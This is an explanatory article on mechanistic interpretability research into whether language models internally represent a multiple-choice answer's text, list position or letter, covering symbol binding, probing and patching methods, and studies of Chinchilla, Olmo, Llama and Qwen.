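# Whether language models encode the answer's text or its letter when they answer multiple-choice questions

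## What a model has to do to answer a multiple-choice question

In a multiple-choice test, a language model gets a question and a short list of possible answers, each with a label, usually a letter. The model has to output the label of the right answer. Researchers and developers often use this format because a program can easily score it by comparing one letter with an answer key. MMLU, a benchmark with roughly 16,000 questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting, works this way. The model has to work out which answer is right and find the letter that belongs to it, and the score doesn't measure these two tasks separately.

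Take this prompt:

```
What colour is a ripe banana?
A. grey
B. yellow
C. blue
D. pink
Answer:
```

The right output is B. The text of an option ("yellow") is its *answer string*, the label the model must output for it (B) is its *answer symbol*, and its place in the list (second) is its *list position*. Shuffling the options or changing the labels alters which string, symbol and position go together, and much of the research on how models answer such questions relies on these changes.

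The banana prompt still requires a little knowledge about bananas. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by stating the answer in the prompt: "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colours. Every model tested could produce the colour word when the prompt had no options, so a model that gets the lettered version wrong is having trouble with the multiple-choice format.

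### Answering with the text and answering with the letter

Researchers used to score language models mostly by giving them the question alone and measuring the probability they assigned to the text of each answer, such as "grey" or "yellow", as a continuation. The most probable text counted as the model's answer. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call this cloze prompting and list its drawbacks. The probability depends on how common a string is in English as well as on how good an answer it is, so an unusual line from *Macbeth* can lose to a plainer one even when the question asks for the line from *Macbeth*. Answers of different lengths need a correction, and the choice of correction can change which answer scores highest. Scoring four options also takes at least four runs of the model, and each run includes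 only one option, so the model can't compare them directly.

The alternative is to put the whole list in the prompt, run the model once, and compare the probabilities of the symbols as the next token:

answer = whichever of A, B, C, D has the highest p(symbol | prompt)

Only the four symbols compete. A model can therefore count as right with B although its most probable next token is something else entirely.

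The two scores can differ a lot, and in either direction. In tests by Robinson and colleagues on OpenBookQA, a set of school-level science questions, GPT-3 scored 57.4% by text, using the best of three scoring methods, but only 41.4% by letter. It evidently had knowledge that it could not use to choose the right letter. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model likewise beat chance by text but hardly by letter. Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on code, by contrast scored 65.6% by text and 83.0% by letter on OpenBookQA.

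Robinson and colleagues named the missing ability *symbol binding*, which means linking each answer string to its symbol so that the model can output the symbol of the option it has chosen. They gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and the most probable symbol was A, for pizza. When they put French beans first and pizza last, the most probable symbol was still A, which now stood for French beans.

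To measure this across models, they presented each question with its options in every possible order and recorded which answer string the model chose. The score is the share of orders in which the model chose its own most frequent answer. The banana prompt has 24 orders. A model that always outputs A scores 25%, because each colour is listed first in six of them, and a model that always chooses "pink" scores 100%. The score measures consistency, regardless of whether the answer is correct. GPT-3 scored about half as high as Codex and the largest InstructGPT model, and GPT-2 scored close to 25%.

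This test measures behaviour, and it is somewhat blunt, because a model might link every colour to its letter correctly and still be so biased towards A that the link never affects its answer. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, found some evidence that weak binding is the larger part of the problem. The bias towards certain options survived ordinary fine-tuning but shrank considerably when they trained the model on the options' text along with the symbols. Reordering also can't distinguish a model that tracks places in a list from one that tracks letters, because when "yellow" moves from second to third place, its letter changes from B to C. Telling the two apart requires examining the model's internals, changing the labels, or both.

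### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Different models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Experimenters usually write their prompts so that each answer symbol is a single token.

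The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called a *hidden state*. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so "yellow" in the banana prompt (assuming it is one token) has 32 hidden states in addition to its starting vector. This sequence of vectors is the token's *residual stream*.

Each layer works by addition. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lightly simplified:

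h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ. The MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, and attention brings in information from other tokens. Each layer adds to the old vector instead of replacing it, so the last hidden state is the starting vector plus everything the layers added.

A hidden state has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) points out that different layers can therefore write different information into different subspaces (sets of directions in that space), where the pieces need not interfere with each other. What a layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it. A single vector can thus hold "yellow" along some directions and "B" along others, and finding one in the vector does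 not show whether it also holds the other.

The attention part of a layer consists of many *attention heads* working in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. A head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes three smaller vectors from the hidden states: a query for the token that receives the information, and a key and a value for each token that might supply it. The head compares the query with every key, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it adds to the receiving token. As a formula, the weight that token t gives to token s is

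weight(t, s) = softmax over s of (query(t) · key(s) / √d)

where d is the length of the query vector and the softmax turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one. Researchers say that a head "attends to" the tokens with large weights.

In the banana prompt, a head working at the final token, the colon after "Answer", might have a query that matches the key at "B", and a value there that raises the probability of outputting B. Another head at the same token might attend to "yellow" instead, but it does not necessarily copy the colour. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head gets its information is separable from what information it takes, and the hidden state at "yellow" can contain other information, such as that this is the second option or that its letter is B.

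The hidden state at a token can depend only on that token and the tokens before it. In a lettered list, each letter comes before the text it labels. If option A is "grey" and option B is "yellow", the hidden state at B can contain the information that B is the second label and that the previous option was "grey", but nothing about "yellow". Lieberum and colleagues note that the model therefore cannot collect each option's text at its letter and then search the letters for the right text. Any link between "yellow" and B has to form at "yellow" or later.

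The same rule limits the information available to a model while it processes an option. At the line break after "yellow", the model can use the question, "grey" and "yellow", but not "blue" or "pink", which come later. The token that ends an option, such as this line break, is called an *option boundary*. Only tokens from the end of the last option onwards can draw on all four colours. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that only the final token can draw on the entire prompt, so it is the natural place to look for a computation that depends on all of it. The model also predicts its answer from the final token's hidden state. Many experiments have looked only there, which is a reasonable start, but the model may already have chosen a colour several tokens earlier.

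### Four things a hidden state might hold

A hidden state taken before the model outputs B might hold the answer string (yellow), the answer symbol (B), or just the list position (second), without the colour or the letter. At the tokens of the options themselves, a hidden state might instead hold a *correctness signal*, a value that reflects how good that option is as an answer. This value would be high at "yellow" and low at "grey", "blue" and "pink". Later layers would still have to compare the four values and retrieve the text, position or letter that goes with the highest one.

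Small changes to the prompt pull the string, the position and the symbol apart:

| Prompt | Answer string | List position | Answer symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. grey, B. yellow, C. blue, D. pink | yellow | second | B |
| A. grey, B. blue, C. yellow, D. pink | yellow | third | C |
| D. grey, C. yellow, B. blue, A. pink | yellow | second | C |
| Q. grey, Z. yellow, R. blue, X. pink | yellow | second | Z |
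| Asked about a clear daytime sky: A. grey, B. blue, C. yellow, D. pink | blue | second | B |

When the letters run from A to D in order, each letter always has the same position, so shuffling the colours can't separate position from symbol. An experiment has to relabel the options, as in the third and fourth rows, to distinguish "second" from "B".

The four possibilities do not exclude each other. A model could hold correctness signals at the option boundaries in its middle layers, the position of the winner at the end of the list, and the symbol at the final token in its last layers. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, take roughly this view of the task, and look separately for the evaluation of each option, the choice of a winner and the binding of the winner to a symbol. Whether a model "encodes the text or the letter" is therefore a well-formed question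 only for a specified layer and token. For some layers and tokens the answer is trivial. The hidden state at the word "yellow" will contain information about that word because the model has just read it. Finding the same information at the colon after "Answer" would be more interesting, though one would still need to check that "grey", "blue" and "pink" are not encoded there just as strongly.

### Three ways to examine a hidden state

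To produce its output, a model takes the final token's hidden state after the last layer and computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary:

logits = W_U · LN(h)

LN is a normalisation that rescales the vector h, and W_U is the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. *Vocabulary projection*, also called the logit lens, applies the same formula to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. If "yellow" has the highest logit at a middle layer for the banana prompt and "B" has the highest at a later layer, that suggests the model moves from the answer's text to its letter.

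A successful projection shows that a hidden state already favours certain tokens in the format the model's output step uses. If the projection fails, the information may still be present, because an earlier layer may hold it in another format or in directions that have little effect on the output matrix's result.

Vocabulary projection fails often enough to matter. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the plain method gives no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. Wiegreffe and colleagues, who rely on vocabulary projection themselves, call negative results in earlier layers "uninformative". Multiple-choice questions add a further difficulty. A projection can find "yellow" and "B" because they are tokens, but "second place in the list" and "this option is a good answer" have no obvious token, so a hidden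 state could encode both while the projection shows noise. A typical MMLU option is also longer than one word, often a whole phrase, and a projection can show at most a fragment of it.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* helps with the difference in format between layers. It trains a simple translation of each layer's hidden state into the last layer's format, so that the projected prediction comes as close as possible to the model's final one. But Barez and colleagues observe that a lens trained this way is good at anticipating the output and may skip the steps in between. In a multiple-choice question the output is a letter, so the tuned lens will probably favour the letter over the answer's text, which is a serious drawback when looking for the text.

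A *linear probe* does not depend on the model's own output format. It is a linear classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from hidden states:

prediction = softmax(W · h + b)

To train a probe, the researcher runs the model on many questions and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The researcher also records the property of interest for each question, such as the list position of the right option, and fits W and b to predict that property from the hidden state. The researcher then tests the probe on questions that were not used to train it. Unlike a projection, a probe can be used to test for properties that have no corresponding token, including list position and correctness.

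A successful probe shows that a linear function can extract the information from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may not use it, and the probe may have found only a correlate of the property.

Barez and colleagues describe training the same kind of probe on random labels as a check on part of this problem. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its accuracy mostly reflects its own capacity rather than the model. This check does not help when two real properties coincide. If the training prompts always list the letters A to D in order, the labels do not distinguish "second" from "B", so the probe cannot have learned to distinguish them, however accurate it is. Finding out which of the two it follows requires testing it on relabelled prompts without retraining.

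*Activation patching* is an intervention in which a researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves a hidden state. The researcher then runs the model on a target prompt with a different answer, replaces the hidden state at the same layer and token with the saved one, and lets the run continue as usual. If the output changes to match the source prompt's answer, the saved state carried information that determines the answer.

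Patching the final token's hidden state from a source prompt into a target prompt can help show what that state carries, if the prompts are chosen so that each possibility predicts a different output. For example, the source could ask for the colour of a clear daytime sky, with the options D. grey, C. blue, B. yellow, A. pink. The right option is the string "blue", in second place, with the symbol C. The target could be the banana question with the options A. yellow, B. grey, C. pink, D. blue, where the right output is A. The state is then patched at one layer after another. If it carries the symbol, the output should become C. If it carries the list position, later layers should look up the second label in the target's list and output B. If it carries the string "blue", they should find that string in the target's list and output D. If it carries nothing decisive at that layer, the output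 stays A. These predictions assume that the later layers carry out the remaining steps on the target's options, which they may not do if the model has already read off the letter elsewhere.

Most patching experiments distinguish fewer possibilities than that. In the simplest design, the source and target contain the same question with the same letters and differ only in the order of the options. Suppose the answer, "yellow", is second in the source and first in the target. If patching changes the model's answer from A to B, the patched state carried either the position or the symbol, but the experiment can't show which. If the state carried only the string, the answer would stay A, because "yellow" is option A in the target. A researcher could then easily and mistakenly conclude that the layer doesn't yet encode the answer.

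If patching the hidden state at one layer and token changes the output, that state is enough to change the answer in that context. The state may still matter if the output stays the same, because the same information may exist elsewhere in the model or later components may compensate for the change.

Lieberum and colleagues worry that compensation may affect their own results, since a component may react to the intervention in a way that it never would in a normal run. Replacing an entire hidden state also changes the string, the position, the symbol and everything else in the vector at once. Wong and colleagues therefore also patch only the part of the vector that lies along a probe's direction. This tests whether the information the probe found affects the output. If the output doesn't change, either the model does not use that information or it uses a version spread over more directions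 than the probe picked out.

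## Chinchilla 70B: heads that find the answer's text and heads that output its letter

Much of the later work on this question starts from Lieberum and colleagues, who studied how Chinchilla gets from the right answer's text to its letter, but not how it determines which answer is right. DeepMind introduced Chinchilla in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and never released it. The model has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, with 64 attention heads in each layer. Researchers had previously traced such mechanisms mostly in far smaller models, such as a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and Lieberum and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the same methods would work at Chinchilla's size.

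### Knowledge without the letter

The team first scored three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU, once by the answer's letter and once by its text, with five solved examples before each question. Random guessing would get 25% of the questions right.

| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle row suggests that the 7-billion-parameter model knew some of the answers but lacked the symbol binding it needed to output their letters. The model scored only seven points above chance by text, but Lieberum and colleagues also built a test that requires no knowledge. It asks which of four options is identical to a given string, such as "concent". Only the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance on this test.

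The smaller models failed this test. Their *loss*, the average of −log p(right letter), was about 1.39, the same as for a model that gives each of the four letters a probability of 1/4. They had evidently learned to answer with A, B, C or D, but not to pick the right one.

Size alone probably doesn't explain the failure. The team suspected that multiple-choice questions were rare in Chinchilla's training data. This fits a later result in the forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, where a Llama 3.2 model with only 3 billion parameters scored above 90% on nearly the same task.

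### Direct and total effect

Lieberum and colleagues ran their main experiments on the 70-billion-parameter model, using only six MMLU topics, chosen because Chinchilla does particularly well on them. They assumed that the letter-choosing mechanism would be easier to find on questions the model usually gets right. The prompts contained no solved examples. Each one labelled its options (A) to (D) and ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token would be a bare letter. The results describe Chinchilla only on questions it usually gets right, although it relied on largely the same components in the "concent" test.

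Because each layer works by addition, one can calculate how much each head and MLP contributes to each letter's logit. For a component with output f at the final token, the contributions are

Δ = W_U · f / RMS

Here W_U is the output matrix, and RMS is the scale factor of the final normalisation, which the team held at its value from the normal run. Subtracting the average over the four letters gives the component's *direct effect*:

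direct effect = Δ(right letter) − mean of Δ over A, B, C and D

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of B and 1 to the logit of each of the other three letters. The mean is 1.5, so if B is right, the head's direct effect is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. A head that adds 3 to all four letters has a direct effect of zero. The measure therefore leaves out components that make the model output a letter rather than some other token. The team found several of these but did not study them further.

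Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 of these components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the summed positive direct effect. As a check, the team saved the outputs of all 45 on one question and inserted them into a run on another question with a different correct letter. This recovered most of Chinchilla's performance, scored against the first question's letter.

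The *total effect* of a component includes what it does through later components, which the direct effect leaves out. To measure it, the team patched one component's output from a source question into a run on a target question, recomputed the later layers, and recorded how much the logit of the source question's correct letter rose relative to the logits of the other three letters.

The two measures agreed only loosely. Head 18 in layer 24 (L24 H18) had a small direct effect and a very large total effect, so it works mostly through later components. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. One of them is L40 H62, the paper's main example of a head that outputs the right letter. Lieberum and colleagues write that they have no satisfying explanation for the mismatch. On questions whose right answer was B, almost all of the 45 components had a negative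 total effect, meaning that patching in a single component's output from such a question tended to make B less likely.

Compensation by later layers may account for some of this. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla complete factual sentences and disabled one attention layer at a time. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more. Some late MLPs normally lowered the logit of the model's top token, and they lowered it less once the attention layer was disabled. A component can therefore have a large direct effect even though removing it changes little. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of the compensation to changes in the scale factor of the final normalisation, which the direct-effect calculation holds fixed. Either mechanism could explain the gap for L40 H62, but not why B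 would behave differently from the other letters.

### The proposed route from text to letter

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the heads among the 45 components by where they attend from the final token. *Correct letter heads* attend to the label of the right option, whichever letter that is. Other heads attend about equally to all four labels, or mostly to one fixed letter. Some heads in late layers attend to the last few tokens of the prompt and probably strengthen information already there. The boundaries between these groups are fuzzy. Most of the 13 MLPs are also specialised. They contribute strongly when one or two particular letters are right, and otherwise contribute little or even do harm. A good part of Chinchilla's performance thus comes from components that work only for some letters, while the correct letter heads look like the core of a more general method.

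For the banana prompt, the route that the team proposes runs as follows:

1. At the final token, heads called *content gatherers*, above all L24 H18, attend to the end of "yellow" and copy information from there.
2. Correct letter heads in later layers, such as L40 H62, use this information to form a query that matches the key at the letter B.
3. They copy the identity of the letter from that token and so raise the logit of B.

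The evidence that the content gatherers feed the correct letter heads comes from *path patching*, which changes only what one component passes to another. Let x be the usual input to a correct letter head at the final token, and f the output of the component under test. The head then receives

x − f(target) + f(source)

while everything else in the run on the target question stays the same. If the head's attention shifts to the source's right letter, the component under test helps to form the head's query. Six heads had the strongest effects of this kind, and L24 H18 had the most consistent one. It attends to the last tokens of the right option's text, as do L19 H51 and L26 H20. These three heads sometimes split their attention between the ends of several options, perhaps because the model is unsure of the answer. L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56 attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt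 instead. The team speculates that they clean up or amplify what the content gatherers have brought in.

In principle, a head could find the right letter from the labels alone, without content gatherers. The hidden state at a label can draw on the options before it, so in the banana prompt the labels C and D can carry the information that the right answer has already appeared. A head could ignore such labels and attend more strongly to each remaining label the more wrong options come before it. It would then attend more to B, the right letter, which follows one wrong option, than to A, which follows none. Lieberum and colleagues think that one head, L30 H45, may do something like this.

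They could test whether the correct letter heads do it too. Each query q and key k is the sum of its average over many prompts, written with a bar, and a remainder δ that depends on the prompt. The match between them then has four parts:

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

Only the term δq · δk, which depends on both remainders, distinguished the right label from the others. If the keys alone marked the right label, q̄ · δk would have singled it out too. So the information about which option is right reaches these heads through the query at the final token, and the keys tell the four labels apart.

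The copying step also depends on many MLPs, mostly after layer 15. At each label, they gradually strengthen a representation of which letter it is, in a form that the correct letter heads can use to raise that letter's logit. Appendix B of the paper calls them "symbol binding MLPs", which is a little misleading because they do not link "yellow" to B. They do the same thing at the letter B whether or not B is the right answer.

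Outside researchers can't rerun these experiments because Chinchilla is closed. The forum post on Llama 3 repeated the direct-effect analysis in three settings. It again found heads that attend to the right option's label and heads that favour one letter, and it also found heads that attend to the line break after the right option. The general pattern therefore also appears outside Chinchilla, though the post did not repeat the path patching used to identify the content gatherers.

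### Three dimensions for four options

The queries and keys of the correct letter heads are long vectors, but the part that tells the four options apart takes up only a few dimensions. Lieberum and colleagues collected the query at the final token and the keys at the four labels for 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and applied *singular value decomposition*, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions captured roughly 65 to 80% of the variance, depending on the head.

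When the team recomputed the attention to the labels with only the three directions, the heads' direct effects stayed about the same. Patching this compressed attention into other runs worked as well as patching the full attention.

The keys of L40 H62 form four tight clusters along these directions, one per label, at the corners of a tetrahedron. When B is right, the query points towards the cluster for B. The queries scatter more than the keys, and the team suggests that this scatter reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer.

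Any four points fit into three dimensions once their average has been subtracted, so the three dimensions don't show whether the points stand for four letters, four list positions or four unrelated things. The tetrahedron is slightly more informative. A running count from one to four could lie along a single line, so the shape suggests four separate categories, but it doesn't show whether a category is "second" or "B".

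### Item number or letter

The team guessed that the three dimensions encode something like "Nth item in a list", and wrote the head's operation as a short program on that basis. Applied to the banana prompt, the program gives each part of the head this content:

| Part of the head | Taken from | Content | In the banana prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | final token | number of the right item | 2 |
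| Keys | the four labels | number of each item | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Values | the four labels | identity of each letter | A, B, C, D |

The head finds the label whose number equals the number in the query, reads its letter and raises that letter's logit. On this account, the query would contain the list position, and the answer symbol would come only from the value.

To test the guess, Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts and checked whether the three dimensions found with ordinary A-to-D lists still worked. Replacing the line breaks with periods or semicolons made little difference, as did deleting the sentence that introduces the questions. To separate position from letter, the team also replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, such as O, E, B and P. The three dimensions should have worked as well as before if they encoded only the item number, and should have been nearly useless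 if they encoded only the identities of the letters A to D. They recovered between a third and a half of the loss.

Some information about an option's place in the list therefore remains when the letters change. Consistent with this, the second option's key after relabelling still points in much the same direction as B's key did, and the queries are usually fairly well aligned too. But the vectors are shorter, so the match between query and key is weaker.

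The weakening has two possible explanations. The dimensions may mix the item number with the identity of the letter, so that part of the signal is lost when other letters replace A to D. Or they may encode only the item number, but less strongly in lists labelled O, E, B, P, which must have been far rarer in Chinchilla's training data than lists labelled A, B, C, D. The paper mentions both possibilities, but the experiment can't show which is right.

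The test with number labels was less useful. Chinchilla did badly on options labelled 1 to 4 even in normal runs, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The team also had to change the prompt format, because "(1)" would have been a single token. Informal checks suggested that the values at the number labels were intact but that the heads barely attended to them. This is odd if the heads match item numbers, since the labels here are the item numbers.

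Labelling the options D, C, B, A would have been a more precise test than using random capitals, because it keeps the familiar letters and changes only their order. Nanda, a member of the team, mentions shuffling A to D in an informal summary, but the paper's list of changes does not include it. Nanda also calls the "nth item" interpretation "pretty messy" in that summary, which seems fair.

The query probably did not encode a label's position in the whole prompt, such as token number 110. The source and target questions differed in length, so a query that encoded this position would have pointed to the wrong token when copied from one to the other, and the patched attention would not have worked as well as it did.

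### What the content gatherers copy

L24 H18 attends to the end of "yellow", and sixteen layers later the query of L40 H62 is supposed to contain the number 2. The paper does not explain how the model gets from "yellow" to that number, and it named the content gatherers for where they attend rather than what they copy.

A query that contained only "yellow" wouldn't help a correct letter head, because the key at B can't contain "yellow". The first label whose key can contain it is C, and matching that key would produce the wrong letter. The final token must therefore contain either the list position or the letter by the time the correct letter heads form their queries. This could happen in two ways. L24 H18 might copy the colour, and a later head might use it to search the list again and find that "yellow" is the second option. L26 H20 is in about the right place for that, since it is two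 layers later and attends to the end of the correct option. Alternatively, L24 H18 might copy the position or the letter from "yellow", which is possible because the model has read the letter B just before that word.

The patching results favour the second account, although the paper does not draw this conclusion. The source and target were separately sampled questions, generally with unrelated options. Suppose the source is the banana question and the target asks what Marx said about the end of religion. If the output of L24 H18 contained only "yellow", inserting it into the Marx run could not make the model favour B, because no option there is yellow and nothing else from the banana run is present. But inserting this head's output alone did shift the attention of the correct letter heads towards the source's right letter. The output must therefore contain the position or the letter, though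 it may contain other information too. The negative total effects on questions with the answer B are a puzzle for this argument and for the rest of the study.

Later work on other models supports this. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 that attend from the final token to the end of an option, usually its line break. They regard these heads as closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct letter heads. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, use "correct letter" for heads that attend to such line breaks, whereas Chinchilla's correct letter heads attend to the letters themselves. In Llama-3, Sun and colleagues found that the hidden states at the ends of the options form four clusters, one for each of A to D, along the directions that the main head reads.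 The members of a cluster can't have the answer's text in common, because the answers differ from question to question. The head copies the information they share almost unchanged. Since the options are always labeled A to D in order, the clusters could stand for positions or for letters.

The path patching in Chinchilla has the same ambiguity, because both questions had their options labelled A to D in order. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) started from the hypothesis that Claude 3.5 Haiku copies the letter to the text of its option and from there to the final token. Wong and colleagues summarise other evidence from 2025 suggesting that models compute an index for the right option and then look up its symbol. Chinchilla's partial success with random capitals fits the index explanation somewhat better, but that test examined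 the correct letter heads, not the content gatherers.

It is even less certain how L24 H18 finds the right option. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that its query holds a compressed version of the question, which matches the option whose text resembles the answer. They did not test this or look for a correctness signal at the options, which could guide the head's attention just as well. Path patching replaces a head's whole output, so it cannot show whether L24 H18 copies the colour along with the position or letter.

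## Olmo, Llama and Qwen: where the letter appears at the final token

Lieberum and colleagues studied one closed model on one benchmark. Wiegreffe and colleagues studied three families of models that anyone can download, to find the layer at which the final token's hidden state determines which answer symbol the model will output. The first version of their paper, from July 2024, used questions with two options. The second, presented in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, used four options and newer models. Most of the results below come from the second version.

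### Three datasets and twelve versions of each question

The team tested ten models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and studied the best one from each family more closely. These were Olmo 7B Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from Meta, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B from Alibaba. The Olmo and Llama models both have 32 layers with 32 attention heads per layer, and the Qwen model has 28 layers with 12 heads per layer.

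Two of the three datasets are the ordinary benchmarks MMLU and HellaSwag, with 1,000 questions sampled from each. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The third dataset, Colors, is the team's own task, with questions like the one about corn, where the prompt states the answer and the model only has to find its symbol. Each prompt contains three solved examples, lists the right colour and three others drawn at random from the dataset's ten, and ends with "The correct answer is:".

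Olmo 7B Instruct scored 100% on Colors with the labels A to D, but only 62.4% on HellaSwag and 53.5% on MMLU. It can match an answer to its letter, so its errors on HellaSwag and MMLU probably come mostly from the difficulty of the questions.

Each question appears in twelve versions, which combine four positions for the right answer with three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4). The solved examples always use the same labels as the question. The team averaged accuracy over the four positions, so a model that always outputs the same label scores 25%. They then ranked the models by their worst result among the three label sets. Most of the models could do the Colors task with all three sets, although lists labelled Q/Z/R/X must be very rare in training data.

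### Patching the final token, layer by layer

The main experiment is the simple patching design in which the source and the target contain the same question. With the corn example, it runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the target prompt, which lists yellow, grey, blue and pink in that order, so that the right output is A. Record the scores of A, B, C and D.
2. Run it on the source prompt, which swaps "yellow" and "grey" so that the right output is B. Save the final token's hidden state after every layer.
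3. Run the target prompt again, but after one chosen layer replace the final token's hidden state with the saved one. Let the later layers run as usual and record the four scores again.
4. Repeat the third step for each layer.

The team used only questions that the model answered correctly in both runs. They recorded the scores as both logits and probabilities because either measure alone can mislead. If a component lowers the logit of a wrong letter whose probability is already near zero, the probabilities may not visibly change. Logits can also rise equally for every token in the vocabulary, which doesn't change the prediction.

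In Olmo 7B Instruct, patching the hidden state after layer 24 (counting from 0) or later layers changed the answer to a Colors question from A to B. Patching it after any earlier layer left the answer as A. Layer 24 was also decisive on HellaSwag, though patches after layers 22 and 23 had a small effect. The result looked much the same whichever letters were correct in the two prompts.

So by the end of layer 24 the final token holds something that determines the letter, and layers 25 to 31 do not change it. Whatever layers 0 to 23 put there either did not affect the choice between the letters or was overridden by what layer 24 added.

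### The letter becomes visible later

In vocabulary projection for the same Olmo model, the logit and the probability of the predicted letter rise most at layers 26 and 29, two and five layers after the answer is settled in the patching experiment. Layer 31, the last, raises the logits of all tokens but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a few more layers must process the information before it produces high scores for particular tokens. If so, between layers 24 and 26 the model relies on information that a projection misses, which Lincroft and colleagues warn can happen.

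Olmo's important layers were largely the same on all three datasets, although its accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 100%. The model therefore probably outputs the letter in the same way for a hard law question as for a question about the colour of corn. Llama's and Qwen's important layers were also largely the same across datasets, though each model had its own. At layer 20, Qwen favoured A quite strongly whichever option was right, but the four letters evened out from about layer 22. The team suspects Qwen favoured A early on because it is such a common token.

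Without the solved examples in the prompt, Olmo was about as accurate, but the predicted letter no longer had nearly all the probability.

In the first version of the paper, Wiegreffe and colleagues compared HellaSwag questions that an older Olmo model got right with questions it got wrong. Both the projections and the patching results depended on which letter the model was going to output and hardly at all on whether that letter was correct, so they showed no separate correctness signal at the final token. This is weak evidence that no such signal exists there, since a projection could easily miss it, and it isn't evidence about correctness signals at the options themselves.

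### Attention separates the letters and MLPs raise them together

The team also projected the output of each part of a layer separately, much as Lieberum and colleagues did for Chinchilla. In Olmo 7B Instruct, the attention and the MLP at layer 29 both raise the logits of the answer symbols considerably. The MLPs raise all four by about the same amount, while attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 puts the predicted letter ahead of the other three.

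This is despite attention having about half as many parameters per layer as the MLP (roughly 67 million against 135 million). But as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, only attention can draw on the rest of the prompt. In each layer, just one to four of the 32 heads noticeably affect any of the letters. The heads that raise the letters are mostly the same ones that separate them, and some work only for particular letters.

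Letter specialists account for a good part of how the older Olmo model chooses a letter, as they do in Chinchilla. The first version of the paper counts 13 components that favoured one letter over the other when the model had two options. Three always favoured A and four always favoured B, though each did so less strongly when the model was about to output the other letter. Three more were active only when the model was about to output B. The remaining three favoured whichever letter the model was about to output, as Chinchilla's correct letter heads do.

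*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a broadly similar order for tasks with a fixed set of answers. In GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama2-7B, an option-collection phase comes before an option-reasoning phase. The two seem to overlap more in Olmo, because MLPs still raise all the letters at layer 29, several layers after attention starts to separate them.

None of this explains layer 24, where the projections show little. The team patched that layer's attention and MLP outputs separately, then each attention head on its own. The effect came from a single attention head. Inserting its output from the source run was enough to promote the source's letter.

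The head's output barely projects onto the letters, so the head must affect the answer mainly through later layers, as L24 H18 does in Chinchilla. It probably supplies the information that the heads at layers 26 to 29 turn into a letter. However, the experiment measured only how the head's output affects the answer, not where in the prompt the head attends.

### Familiar letters first, then Q, Z, R or X

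Relabelling the options changes this result for some models. Suppose the options are Q. grey, Z. yellow, R. blue and X. pink, and the correct output is Z. In the projections of Olmo 7B Instruct, A, B, C and D first gain a noticeable probability, although the prompt doesn't use them as labels. At layer 29 the model switches abruptly to Q, Z, R and X. Qwen makes the same switch at layer 23. Both models do the same with a second set of unusual labels, O, E, B and P.

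The patching results match the projections. When the source is a list labelled Q, Z, R, X and the target one labelled A to D, the source's letter clearly dominates only from layer 29 on, rather than from layer 24. Wiegreffe and colleagues think the late switch may explain why some models do badly with unusual labels, since few layers remain for corrections.

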